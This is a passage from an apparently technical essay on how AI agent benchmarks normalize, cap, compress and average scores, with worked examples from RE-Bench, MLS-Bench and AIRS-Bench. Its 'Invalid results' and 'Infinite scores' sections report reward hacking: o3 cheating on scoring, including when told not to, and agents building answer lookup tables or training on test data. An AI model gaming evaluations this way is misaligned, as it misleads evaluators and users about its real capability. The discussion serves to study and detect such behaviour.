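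Capping scores hides differences between results beyond the cap. On the two graph-learning tasks, the agents GLM-5.1, Kimi-2.6 and GLM-4.7 all average −1.000. Scores can't go below −1, so each agent must have scored −1, or within rounding of it, on both tasks. Their uncapped scores could have been −1.1 or −50. Random search, which tries settings blindly, averages −0.463 on the same tasks.

At the top, a cap also lowers the average of systems that are close to the expert. The sampling error on the Rust task is about 0.2 for a system exactly as good as the reference solution. Without a cap, lucky and unlucky samples balance and the system averages 1 over many samples. With a cap at 1, the unlucky samples still count in full, but the lucky ones count only as 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average becomes

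1 − 0.2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.92

Even the expert's solution would average 0.92 if it were tested again on fresh problems, so a system would need to be clearly better than the expert to average close to 1.

Capping scores at 1 before averaging them can give a different result from capping the average. If two runs score 0.6 and 1.4, capping each run and then averaging gives 0.8, while averaging first and then capping gives 1. An evaluator who caps scores needs to state which order they used.

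*AgentHPOBench* also reports an uncapped measure called anchor attainment, which, like the quality score of Wang and colleagues, is a ratio to the reference. The configuration that reached 92.0% against a reference of 90.5% would have an attainment of 101.7%. This shows that the agent beat the reference but doesn't restore the score of 4.

The capped score and the attainment ratio can rank the same results differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher average capped score in the benchmark's own software (0.407) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (0.332), but its attainment is higher in Claude Code (82.2% against 79.5%). Unlike the capped score, attainment has no cap and is measured from zero, and we can't tell from the published averages which difference caused the reversal.

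### Compressed scales

A compressed scale keeps every result below a maximum, but lets a better result score higher all the way up. *MLS-Bench*, published in May 2026, sets the worst of its human-designed baselines at 0 and the best at 0.5. For metrics with no theoretical limit, it uses the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 1:

compressed score = 2σ(z) − 1, where z = (x − floor) / λ and λ = (ref − floor) / ln 3

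Here "floor" is the worst baseline's result and "ref" the best baseline's. With these two as the anchors, the ordinary normalized score is s = (x − floor) / (ref − floor), so z = s·ln 3 and e^(−z) = 3^(−s). Substituting gives

compressed score = 2 / (1 + 3^(−s)) − 1 = (3^s − 1) / (3^s + 1)

- s = 1: (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5
- s = 2: (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8
- s = 3: (27 − 1) / (27 + 1) ≈ 0.93

The factor ln 3 sets the best baseline's score to exactly 0.5. Doubling the best baseline's progress raises the score to 0.8, and tripling it raises the score only to 0.93.

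When a metric has a theoretical limit, *MLS-Bench* sets that limit at 1 and uses a power instead:

compressed score = ((x − floor) / (bound − floor))^γ

The exponent γ again gives the best baseline a score of 0.5. This form accounts for how much room for improvement the task leaves. The table applies it to the anchors of two RE-Bench tasks, with the starting solution as the floor and the expert's solution as the reference.

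| Open score | Chatbot win rate | Compressed | Rust problems solved | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 0.15 | 6.5% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.50 | 13% | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 97.4% | 0.90 | 18.2% | 0.56 |
| 1.48 | 100% | 1.00 | 19.3% | 0.57 |
| 7.7 | impossible | | 100% | 1.00 |

The power form separates the two systems that scored 1.4, giving 0.90 to the nearly perfect chatbot and 0.56 to the Rust solver that still fails on most problems. But it distorts scores below the reference. On the Rust task γ is about 0.34, and an exponent below 1 makes the curve very steep near zero. Solving one of the 175 problems would score 0.17, a third of the expert's score, even though the expert solved 23. On the chatbot task γ is about 1.76, so a system that made half of the expert's progress gets less than a third of the expert's score.

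On a compressed scale, the reference's score can also shift when evaluators combine metrics. *MLS-Bench* tests each method in at least three settings, such as different datasets, and takes the geometric mean of the scores. If one baseline scores 0.5 in one setting and 0.3 in another, and a second baseline does the reverse, each has a geometric mean of about 0.39, although the best score in each setting is 0.5. A baseline can also exceed 0.5 by reaching a metric's theoretical limit. In the published results, which multiply scores by 100, the best human baselines average between 35.2 and 47.6, depending on the research area.

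Gemini 3.1 Pro's final submissions score below 50 in all 12 areas, but they beat the best human baseline in three of them: language models, optimization and theory, and deep learning. A score of 50 therefore does not mark the human level in these results.

### A straight line with a tail

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) departs from a linear scale only above the reference. Its benchmark tests black-box optimization, the search for the best input to a process whose inner workings are hidden, using a limited number of trials. The tasks include tuning a database and placing components on a chip.

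The reference is an optimization program based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting the results of trials not yet made. Chen and colleagues run it with the same starting trials and the same number of new trials as each agent. The best starting trial scores 0 and the program's final result scores 0.6. When the best possible result is unknown, they use

- 0.6·s, for results no better than the reference
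- 1 − 0.4·e^(−1.5·(s − 1)), for better results

The factor 1.5 makes the slope 0.6 per unit of s on both sides of the reference, so the curve has no corner there.

| Open score | Capped at 1 | *MLS-Bench*, logistic form | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Below the reference, equal steps in the raw metric still give equal steps in the score, which the logistic form doesn't guarantee. Above it, the scale flattens quickly. With scores rounded to two decimals, every result beyond about 3.9 times the reference's distance from the start appears as 1.00, compared with about 5.5 times for the logistic form. Rounding therefore caps a compressed scale too, but only for much better results.

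When Chen and colleagues know the optimum, they avoid the tail by scoring linearly from 0.6 at the reference to 1 at the optimum. If the reference program fails to improve on the starting trials, which would make the gap zero, they drop the reference and divide by the spread of the starting results. The anchors don't depend on the agents being compared, so adding an agent doesn't change the other agents' scores.

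Compression limits the damage from a small gap between the starting solution and the reference, but doesn't make the task more informative. If the reference program barely improves on the starting trials, a result slightly better than the reference exceeds it by many times the gap and scores almost 1. A result that just misses the reference can score anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The task then behaves much like a pass-or-fail test whose threshold is within the noise.

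The published score gives 30% weight to the final result and 70% to the average over the whole search, so the reference program itself scores below 0.6. On the five tasks that Chen and colleagues use to compare leading models, the reference program averages 0.493, while GPT-6 Astra leads with 0.591. A reader who takes 0.6 as the reference level would conclude that Astra fell just short of a standard numerical method, when it beat that method by about 0.1.

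### Invalid results

All of these scales depend on the recorded result being genuine. An AI system can also raise its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports this behaviour in models from several developers. The table gives METR's counts for an early version of OpenAI's o3 and includes HCAST, METR's larger collection of mostly software tasks, for comparison.

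| Tasks | Runs judged to be cheating | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Foundry script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Rust problems | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| GPU kernel | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Other RE-Bench tasks counted | 0 | 55 | 0% |
| RE-Bench total | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| HCAST | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

Many of the 39 attempts failed, so fewer than 39 scores were inflated. METR left the restricted language model task out of the count. Models often broke that task's rules, frequently with very high scores, but METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rules.

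Successful cheating can score far higher than honest work. A Rust run recorded as solving every problem scores 7.7. That adds 1.1 to a seven-task mean, so a system could score 0 on the other six tasks and still appear to beat the experts. On the LLM Foundry task, a recorded time of one second scores 5.3, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.2, and a recorded time of zero gives an infinite score.

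METR excludes successful cheating runs from its reported results, though it accepts that it may miss some. Suppose a system scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in three honest runs, and a fourth, invalid run records 7.7. The result depends on what the evaluator does with the fourth run:

| Treatment of the invalid run | Mean of the runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2.38 | 7.7 |
| Cap it at 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
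| Exclude it | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Score it 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

A cap reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the invalid run still counts as matching the expert and beats all three valid runs. The damage is greatest when an evaluator keeps only the best of several runs, as METR did for the DeepSeek models, because one undetected invalid run then determines the result.

Excluding the run makes sense if the aim is to estimate what the system can do when it works honestly. But a system may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck, in which case exclusion removes its weakest runs and inflates its average score. Exclusion can also leave no runs to average. If all 21 attempts to cheat on the LLM Foundry task had succeeded, o3 would have had no score there. A score of 0 makes more sense if the aim is to measure how much useful work a user would get, because a faked result gives the user none.

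An open scale makes invalid results easier to find. METR looked for unusually high scores on RE-Bench and then read the suspicious runs. That method doesn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass-or-fail and no score exceeds 1, so METR had another model read the transcripts.

Searching for high scores and using a model to look for reward hacking both miss some cases. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the five cases found in total, the score search found three and the model-based check found four. A high score is also weak evidence of reward hacking when honest results vary a lot. On the Rust task, a system at the expert's level can score 1.4 through sampling error alone, so an invalid result of 1.3 wouldn't stand out.

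Instructions did not remove the need to check for cheating. METR gave o3 the LLM Foundry task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and 70% to 95% when one of four instructions was added, including a plain request not to cheat. METR knows of only one comparable case among the human experts it paid to attempt its tasks, so cheating probably did little to raise the human average of 0.64.

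To keep the average stable and still have a chance of catching invalid results, an evaluator can store the uncapped scores, inspect the extreme ones, and cap or compress scores only when averaging.

### Replacing the reference

When most systems beat the reference, evaluators can switch to a stronger one. On an open scale, this rescales every score on the task by the same factor, just as an error in the reference does. If a new Rust reference solved 26% of the problems, every Rust score would halve. A score of 1 would then require a better result, and the task would count for less in an average, but the evaluator would learn nothing new about the task.

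The case for replacing the reference is stronger on a capped scale. With the old Rust reference, systems that solve 13% and 26% of the problems both score 1. With the new one, they score 0.5 and 1. A new reference also helps on a compressed scale, where it moves the best systems off the flat part of the curve.

The main drawback of replacing the reference is that new scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Uncapped scores can be converted exactly for each task, but an average can't be converted without the task scores behind it. Suppose system A scores 0.4 and 1.6 on two tasks and system B scores 1.2 and 0.8, so both average 1.0. If the new reference is twice as far from the starting solution on the second task, scores on that task halve, and A's average falls to 0.6 and B's to 0.8.

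Capped scores are harder to convert to a new reference than uncapped ones. If the new reference doubles the gap from the starting solution, an old capped score of exactly 1 could become anything from 0.5 upwards, so the evaluator needs the raw result to recompute it. Replacing the reference is most useful on capped scales, but it also makes old scores hardest to convert there, unless the evaluator kept the raw results.

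Changing the tasks also breaks comparability with earlier scores. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader quotes METR's warning that its new measurements are not directly comparable with its earlier ones because it had updated the HCAST task set. The reader asks whether METR had retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new set. Changing the reference is less disruptive because old results can be rescored without new runs, but it still leaves two sets of published figures under the same benchmark name.

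Replacing references can also hide progress. If an evaluator gives each year's best result a score of 1, the best system scores 1 every year, however much systems improve. Replacing only the references that systems have passed has a similar but subtler effect. Tasks on which AI systems do well get harder references while the others keep their old ones, so the average score rises more slowly than the systems improve.

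A new reference could come from human experts or from the system being scored. Experts would presumably need even longer to write solutions better than METR's originals. Using the system's own best solution would take less work, but a score of 1 would then no longer represent the level of a human expert.

A compromise is to add an anchor instead of moving one. The evaluator keeps the original expert at 1, sets the stronger solution at 2, and draws a straight line between them:

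score above 1 = 1 + (x − r) / (r′ − r)

Chen and colleagues do something similar when they know the optimum. With a second Rust reference at 52%, a system that solves 26% of the problems would score 1.33 instead of 2. Scores up to 1 stay the same, so results below the expert's level remain comparable with earlier ones, and evaluators need to recompute only scores above 1.

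## Logarithmic, linear and speed-up scales

Apart from the scores of the two anchors, every score depends on the quantity the evaluator puts into the formula. On the LLM Foundry task, this could be the running time in seconds, its logarithm, or the speed-up, which is the starting time divided by the achieved time. In all three cases, the starting script scores 0, the expert's script scores 1, and a faster script scores higher than a slower one, but the distances between scores differ, sometimes by a lot.

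### One script on three scales

The starting script takes 272 seconds and the expert's takes 94. A script that takes x seconds scores

- linear: (272 − x) / (272 − 94)
- logarithmic: ln(272 / x) / ln(272 / 94)
- speed-up: (272 / x − 1) / (272 / 94 − 1)

The logarithmic score is the usual formula applied to the logarithms of the times, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The denominators are 178 seconds for the linear scale, 1.063 for the logarithmic scale and 1.894 for the speed-up scale.

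| Running time | Linear | Logarithmic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 544 s | −1.53 | −0.65 | −0.26 |
| 272 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 s | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 94 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 47 s | 1.26 | 1.65 | 2.53 |
| 10 s | 1.47 | 3.11 | 13.8 |
| 1 s | 1.52 | 5.28 | 143 |

A system that halves the expert's time can score 1.26 or 2.53, depending on the scale. Between the starting solution and the expert reference, the linear score is the highest of the three and the speed-up score is the lowest. Outside that range, the order reverses.

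The linear score cannot exceed 272 / 178, or 1.53, because no script takes less than zero seconds. The expert saved 178 of the 272 seconds, which leaves at most 94 more to save. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and each halving of the running time adds ln 2 / 1.063, or 0.65, whether the script starts from 272 seconds or from two. The speed-up score has no upper limit either, but it has a lower limit of −0.53, which it approaches as the script gets slower.

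The choice of scale matters more when the expert's speed-up, R, is larger. Here R is 2.89. A script that scores 0.5 on the logarithmic scale scores √R / (1 + √R) on the linear scale and 1 / (1 + √R) on the speed-up scale. If the expert had made the script only 10% faster, these scores would be 0.51 and 0.49, and the choice of scale would matter little for scores between 0 and 1. If the expert had made it 100 times faster, the scores would be 0.91 and 0.09.

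Since the base of the logarithm cancels out of the score, an evaluator could even use the expert's speed-up, 2.89, as the base. The denominator is then 1, and the score is simply the exponent in

272 / x = 2.89^s

A logarithmic score is the power to which the expert's speed-up must be raised to equal the system's speed-up. With an expert speed-up of 2.89, a score of 2 means the system's script is 2.89² ≈ 8.4 times as fast as the starting script, and a score of 0.5 means it is √2.89 = 1.7 times as fast.

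### The constant in log(loss − 1.5)

Unlike the base, the 1.5 that METR subtracts from the loss does change the scores. On the embedding task, where the loss starts at 10.5 and the reference reaches 2.8, a system that reaches 4.0 scores

(ln 9 − ln 2.5) / (ln 9 − ln 1.3) = 1.281 / 1.935 = 0.66

The first system would score 0.73 with a plain logarithm of the loss and 0.84 on a linear scale. The table also includes other constants and a second system, which beats the expert with a loss of 2.0.

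| Quantity scored | Loss of 4.0 | Loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| loss | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| log(loss) | 0.73 | 1.25 |
| log(loss − 1.0) | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| log(loss − 1.5) | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| log(loss − 1.9) | 0.62 | 1.97 |

The exact constant makes only a modest difference to the scores of solutions worse than the expert's. For better solutions, the score rises steeply as the loss approaches the constant, and METR's formula gives no score for a loss below 1.5.

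METR's repository notes give the formula but don't explain the 1.5. It seems to stand for a loss no model could get below. Nobody can predict the next word of a web page with certainty, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. If that floor is 1.5, then loss − 1.5 is the avoidable part, and the score measures the ratio by which the system reduced it. METR's use of the same constant on both tasks fits this reading, since it tests both on the same collection of web text, OpenWebText.

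But such a floor is an estimate. By the same reasoning, the system with a loss of 2.0 should score 1.35 if the true floor were 1.0, or 1.97 if it were 1.9, instead of 1.49. METR may instead have chosen 1.5 only to give more weight to improvements at low losses, in which case the floor is a convention and has no correct value.

The same constant also has less effect on the restricted language model task, whose reference loss of 4.6 is further above 1.5. On that task, a loss halfway between the anchors scores 0.42 with the constant and 0.44 with a plain logarithm. On the embedding task, a halfway loss scores 0.29 with the constant and 0.35 with a plain logarithm.

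### AIRS-Bench's distance to the optimum

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, apply a logarithm to every task, including those scored by accuracy. They first convert a raw result x into

φ(x) = −log₁₀ |x − o|

where o is the best possible value of the metric, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for a prediction error. The normalized score is then

(φ(x) − φ(w)) / (φ(r) − φ(w))

where w is the worst result that any agent produced in any run, and r is the published record. A run that fails to produce a valid submission scores 0, the same as the worst result.

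Lupidi and colleagues call φ the "march of 9s" transform, after a phrase that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized for making a system ever more reliable. An accuracy of 0.9 gives φ = 1, 0.99 gives 2, and 0.999 gives 3. They argue that going from 0.99 to 0.999 is as significant as going from 0.9 to 0.99, because each step cuts the remaining distance to the optimum tenfold. The score has the same form as METR's score for running time, with the distance to the optimum in place of the number of seconds.

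One of the 20 tasks is a set of 300 maths word problems called SVAMP, with a record accuracy of 0.942. An earlier agent's best run, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, include for comparison, solved 65% of them. The worst accuracy is 0, so φ(w) = 0 and the score is

log₁₀(0.35) / log₁₀(0.058) = −0.456 / −1.237 = 0.37

On a linear scale the same run would score 0.65 / 0.942, or 0.69.

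| Problems wrong, out of 300 | Accuracy | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.06 | infinite |

The logarithmic and linear scales nearly agree when every result is far from the optimum. On AIRS-Bench's code generation task, where the record is only 0.187, a result of 0.281 scores 1.59 on the logarithmic scale and 1.50 on the linear one.

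Lupidi and colleagues also computed linear scores, which they consider simple to interpret but less faithful to progress when the distance to the optimum is very small. Their scores for the 20 tasks average about 0.21 on the logarithmic scale and 0.33 on the linear one. The scale also changes how the tasks rank. Predicting the spatial extent of a molecule's electrons has an average score of 0.32 on the logarithmic scale, the fifth highest, and 0.68 on the linear scale, the highest. Classifying pairs of sentences drops from first on the logarithmic scale, with 0.48, to sixth on the linear scale, with 0.52.

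A logarithmic scale is hard to avoid when the worst result is extremely bad. Another AIRS-Bench task is to predict a molecule's free energy, and the record is an average error of 7.53 millielectronvolts. In the results of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an error of 17.6 scores 0.970. Solving the formula for w gives an implied worst error of roughly ten trillion. On a linear scale where that error scores 0, an error of a billion millielectronvolts would score 0.9999.

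The logarithm keeps reasonable answers only just distinguishable. Because the scale from 0 to 1 now spans about twelve powers of ten, a system with a tenth of the record error would score only 1.08, whereas cutting the remaining distance tenfold on SVAMP adds 0.81 to the score. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios therefore add equal amounts to the score within a task, but the same ratio can add ten times as much on one task as on another.

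### Infinite scores

An exact optimum has a distance of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Hambardzumyan and colleagues had this problem on two tasks, with an accuracy of 1.0 in at least one run on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, and in one run in four on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues print the infinity sign in their table for both the best run and the mean of the runs, and explain in the caption that such scores usually come from unfair solutions. Their audit of the code supports this. The perfect FinQA run had downloaded the dataset's public repository, extracted the answers and built a lookup table from them. On the pronoun task, the agent had trained on the data that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. The researchers do not cap or replace the infinite scores. For the benchmark as a whole, they count tasks instead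 of averaging scores, which keeps the overall result finite. The agent beat the record on 11 of the 20 tasks, but on only six with methods they considered clean.

On FinQA, one fake result makes the mean score of the four runs infinite on the logarithmic scale. Their mean accuracy is 0.671, which is below the record of 0.780 and would score 0.73. The other three runs have a mean accuracy of about 0.56, which would score about 0.54. On a linear scale, the four runs average 0.86. This is still too high because it includes the fake result, but no single run can score more than 1 / 0.780, or 1.28.

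A system can also get an infinite score without cheating. One that solves 99.8% of problems like SVAMP's would get all 300 right in about 55% of runs, because the test is too short to expose its errors. An evaluator could count a perfect run as half an error, which on SVAMP gives a score of 2.25. The half is arbitrary, but the score then reflects how little 300 problems can show about error rates below one in 300.

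AIRS-Bench's scale is still used to average scores. *AI Research Preference Models*, published in August 2026, reports that helping an agent choose which experiments to run raised its mean score from 0.684 to as much as 0.729. If each figure is an ordinary mean over all tasks and runs, a single run that reached an optimum would have made it infinite, so either no run did or the evaluators handled such runs separately.

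### Perplexity and loss

*AI4AI-Bench* takes a logarithm on only one of its ten tasks, the pruned language model, and for a different reason. The metric there is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so taking the logarithm recovers the loss.

This is why the submission that lowered the perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 has two figures, 71% and 30%. The 71% is its progress in perplexity. Its loss fell from ln 53.4 = 3.98 to ln 16.2 = 2.79, and the optimum is ln 1 = 0, so it covered 1.19 out of 3.98, or 30%. *AI4AI-Bench* calls 30% the correct figure, on the grounds that only the logarithm puts perplexity on the same scale as the benchmark's likelihood tasks, such as the molecule generator. The benchmark applies no transformation to metrics that already measure value in equal steps, which it assumes is true of success rates and the aesthetic score.

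This is a good argument for treating loss and perplexity alike, since they are the same measurement in two forms. It doesn't settle whether equal steps of loss are the right unit, and METR evidently thinks they aren't, because it takes a further logarithm of the loss. "Logarithmic" therefore describes opposite choices in the two benchmarks. A logarithmic score for perplexity is a linear score for loss, which is the scale METR rejected. The system that lowered the embedding task's loss from 10.5 to 4.0 can be scored at every step of this ladder:

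| Quantity scored | Start | Reference | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity | 36,316 | 16.4 | 54.6 | 0.999 |
| loss, or log(perplexity) | 10.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| log(loss) | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| log(loss − 1.5) | 2.20 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

A reader who knows only that a benchmark uses a "log scale" can't tell which row applies.

### Is halving the time always worth the same?

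The best argument for a logarithmic scale on running time is that the speed-ups from many optimizations multiply. The expert's speed-up of 2.89 could consist of one change that halves the running time and another that makes the script 1.45 times as fast. The halving saves 136 seconds if it comes first and 94 if it comes second, so it adds 0.76 or 0.53 to the score on the linear scale. On the logarithmic scale it adds 0.65 in either order.

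Other optimizations save a fixed amount of time. Suppose the script spends 100 seconds loading data and 172 seconds training. Removing the loading saves 100 seconds however long the training takes, so it always adds 0.56 to the score on the linear scale. On the logarithmic scale it adds 0.43 if it comes first and 0.73 if the training time has already been halved. Real scripts contain improvements of both kinds, so neither scale gives every change a fixed value.

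### Does progress get harder near the optimum?

Lupidi and colleagues argue for the logarithm on the grounds that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Language model training offers some evidence for this. The introduction to *AI4AI-Bench* cites a power law under which each halving of the distance to the lowest possible loss takes several times more training text than the one before. If this holds and difficulty is measured by the amount of text, a linear scale badly undervalues late progress. A logarithmic scale also undervalues it, because it gives every halving the same credit. Its score rises by the same amount each time the text is multiplied by a given factor.

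The pattern is less reliable for other metrics. The nearest optimum may be unreachable for reasons unrelated to skill, such as wrong answers in the test set. If 2% of SVAMP's official answers were wrong, a flawless solver would get 0.98, and distances should be measured from that score. An accuracy of 0.97 would then score 1.41 instead of 1.23. Sometimes the last gains are the easiest because a shortcut achieves them all at once, as the lookup table did on FinQA, so a sudden jump to the optimum is a better reason to inspect a run than to give it a very high score.

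Difficulty can also be measured without assuming a curve if enough people have attempted the task. On a separate set of tasks from data science competitions, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report the agent's percentile among the human entrants. They note that gains near the top are harder because each requires passing more skilled competitors. RE-Bench can't easily use percentiles because its 61 experts are spread over seven tasks.

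METR leaves percentages linear. This makes little difference for the Rust task, because both anchors are far from 100%. A system that solves 6.5% of the problems scores 0.50 on METR's scale and would score 0.48 with AIRS-Bench's transform. The transform would change the chatbot scores more. A win rate of 69.5% would score 0.37 instead of 0.50, and one of 97.4% would score 2.56 instead of 1.40.

### Which scale matches practical value?

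The right scale depends on what the user holds fixed. If a company has to fine-tune a fixed number of models, its computing bill is proportional to the running time. Moving from 272 to 94 seconds saves 178 seconds per run, and halving the time again saves only 47 more. The linear scale measures these savings exactly.

If the company instead has a fixed number of machines and an endless list of experiments, it gains by doing more runs. One machine completes about 318 runs a day at 272 seconds each, 919 at 94 seconds and 1,838 at 47 seconds. The second improvement now adds more runs than the first, 919 against 601, and the speed-up scale measures this gain exactly.

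The logarithmic scale has no business case as simple as those for the linear and speed-up scales. It lies between the other two, which is a reason to choose it when a benchmark's designers can't know how people will use the result. It also suits tests of engineering skill, where the evaluator wants to measure the solver's ability and nobody will use the faster script. That seems closer to METR's purpose, though METR doesn't make this argument in its notes.

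The same two cases apply to accuracy. When every wrong answer takes the same effort to fix, the linear scale is right, because going from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents 90 errors per thousand answers and going from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents nine. When a system has to take many steps in a row and one error ruins the whole job, it lasts an average of 10 steps at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Each additional nine is then worth more than the one before, so even the logarithmic scale, which treats them as equal, understates the later gains.

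A linear scale has a direct interpretation for loss. A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text, and the size of the compressed file is proportional to the loss. Lowering the loss from 4 to 3 therefore saves as much storage as lowering it from 3 to 2. However, few people train language models to compress files, and nobody has a similarly exact rule for how useful a model is at a given loss.

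### What each scale allows one to compare

S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classifies scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, one can make any change that preserves the order, so only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, one can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add any constant. The zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, but the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 15°C. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one can change only the unit. Stevens held that a mean requires at least an interval scale.

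Running time in seconds is a ratio scale. A normalized score made from it is an interval scale, because changing the starting solution or reference multiplies all the scores by one constant and adds another. The ratio of two scores therefore has limited meaning. On the linear scale, the 47-second script scores 1.26 and the 160-second script 0.63, a ratio of 2, because the faster script saved twice as many seconds from the 272-second start. If METR had supplied a starting script that took 200 seconds, the scores would be 1.44 and 0.38, a ratio of 3.8.

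On any one scale, changing the starting solution or the reference does not change the ratio of two score differences. The step from 94 to 47 seconds is 0.71 times as large as the step from 160 to 94 on the linear scale, 1.30 times as large on the logarithmic scale and 2.42 times as large on the speed-up scale. Which step is larger therefore depends on the scale. Only the order of the three running times is the same on all three.

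Running time has a true zero, so under Stevens's classification both differences and ratios of times are meaningful, and an evaluator can build a score on either. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, moving the zero changes every ratio and so every logarithmic score. The 1.5 therefore needs a justification, while the base of the logarithm doesn't. If 1.5 is the true floor of the loss, METR is measuring from a real zero. If it isn't, the ratios depend on a number somebody picked. Other metrics have no usable zero. The aesthetic score in *AI4AI-Bench* runs from −12.76 for an uninformative image generator to an optimum of 23.23, so a plain logarithm of it would be undefined for some results. Even a linear score assumes that a rise from 5 to 6 matters as much as a rise from 15 to 16.

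Statisticians have objected to treating Stevens's classification as a set of rules. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), Frederic Lord told the story of a professor who sells football players the numbers for their shirts. When the first-year students complain that theirs are suspiciously low, a statistician averages the numbers and shows that a fair draw would rarely produce a mean that low. Shirt numbers are only labels, so the average is meaningless by Stevens's rules, but the statistician can still use it to answer the students' question. Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that a scale's type depends on the question asked of the data and isn't a fixed property of the numbers.

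The right scale for running times depends on the evaluator's question. To find out whether a change to a system made its scripts reliably faster, an evaluator can use any of the three scales, because only the order of the times matters and all three rank the scripts the same way. To estimate a computing bill, the evaluator has to average seconds, as the linear scale does. Suppose a system's two runs produce scripts that take 47 and 188 seconds. Their mean linear score is 0.87, which is worse than the expert's and corresponds to 117.5 seconds, the ordinary average of the two times. Their mean logarithmic score is 1.00, which matches the expert's and corresponds to 94 seconds, because averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean. Their mean speed-up score is 1.38, which is better than the expert's and corresponds to 75.2 seconds.

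## Averaging scores across tasks

Most benchmarks summarize a system with the mean of its normalized scores on all the tasks. This mean weights the normalized scores equally, but each task's anchors determine how much a given improvement raises its score.

### Anchors as weights

For n tasks, write xᵢ, bᵢ and rᵢ for the system's result, the starting result and the reference result on task i. The mean score is

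S = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) / (rᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ xᵢ / (rᵢ − bᵢ) − (1/n) Σ bᵢ / (rᵢ − bᵢ)

The last sum contains only anchors, so it is the same for every system and can't affect the ranking. The other sum weights each raw result by 1 / (rᵢ − bᵢ). With the anchors in METR's repository notes, solving one more percentage point of the Rust problems raises that task's normalized score by 0.01 / 0.13 = 0.077, while one more point of win rate raises the chatbot task's score by 0.01 / 0.31 = 0.032. A system that gained one point on the Rust task and lost two points of win rate would therefore have a higher mean.

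The table gives the improvement that adds 0.1 to the score on each RE-Bench task, which is 0.014 on a seven-task mean.

| Task | Improvement worth 0.1 |
|---|---|
| LLM Foundry script | running time 10.1% shorter |
| GPU kernel | running time 10.3% shorter |
| Corrupted embedding | loss − 1.5 smaller by 17.6% |
| Restricted language model | loss − 1.5 smaller by 6.6% |
| Scaling law | 0.06 on the combined metric |
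| Chatbot | 3.1 points of win rate |
| Rust problems | 1.3 points, or 2.3 of the 175 problems |

The same proportional cut in (loss − 1.5) counts 2.8 times as much on the restricted language model task as on the embedding task, because the expert improved less on the starting solution in the restricted task.

A small gap between the starting solution and the expert can mean that the task is hard, but it can also mean that the starting solution was already good or that the expert stopped early, and then the task's large weight doesn't reflect difficulty. These weights are usually defended on the grounds that the expert's progress measures difficulty, so a unit of progress deserves more credit where the expert made little. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for normalizing in *MLRC-Bench*, which sets research agents seven tasks from machine learning competitions. They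 note that tasks differ in difficulty and that an official baseline may be weak or strong.

A task's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the systems' results on it differ. If every system solved between 10% and 12% of the Rust problems, that task could separate two systems by at most 0.15, despite its large weight. Chatbots with win rates between 40% and 80% would differ by up to 1.29.

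### A rank reversal

Suppose agent A gets the LLM Foundry script down to 47 seconds and solves 6.5% of the Rust problems, while agent B gets it down to 94 seconds and solves 13%. B matches the expert on both tasks, so it scores 1 on each whatever the scale. A's mean depends on how the evaluator scores running time.

| Scoring of running time | A on LLM Foundry | A on Rust | A's mean | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
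| Linear | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic | 1.65 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Speed-up | 2.53 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Any of these, capped at 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

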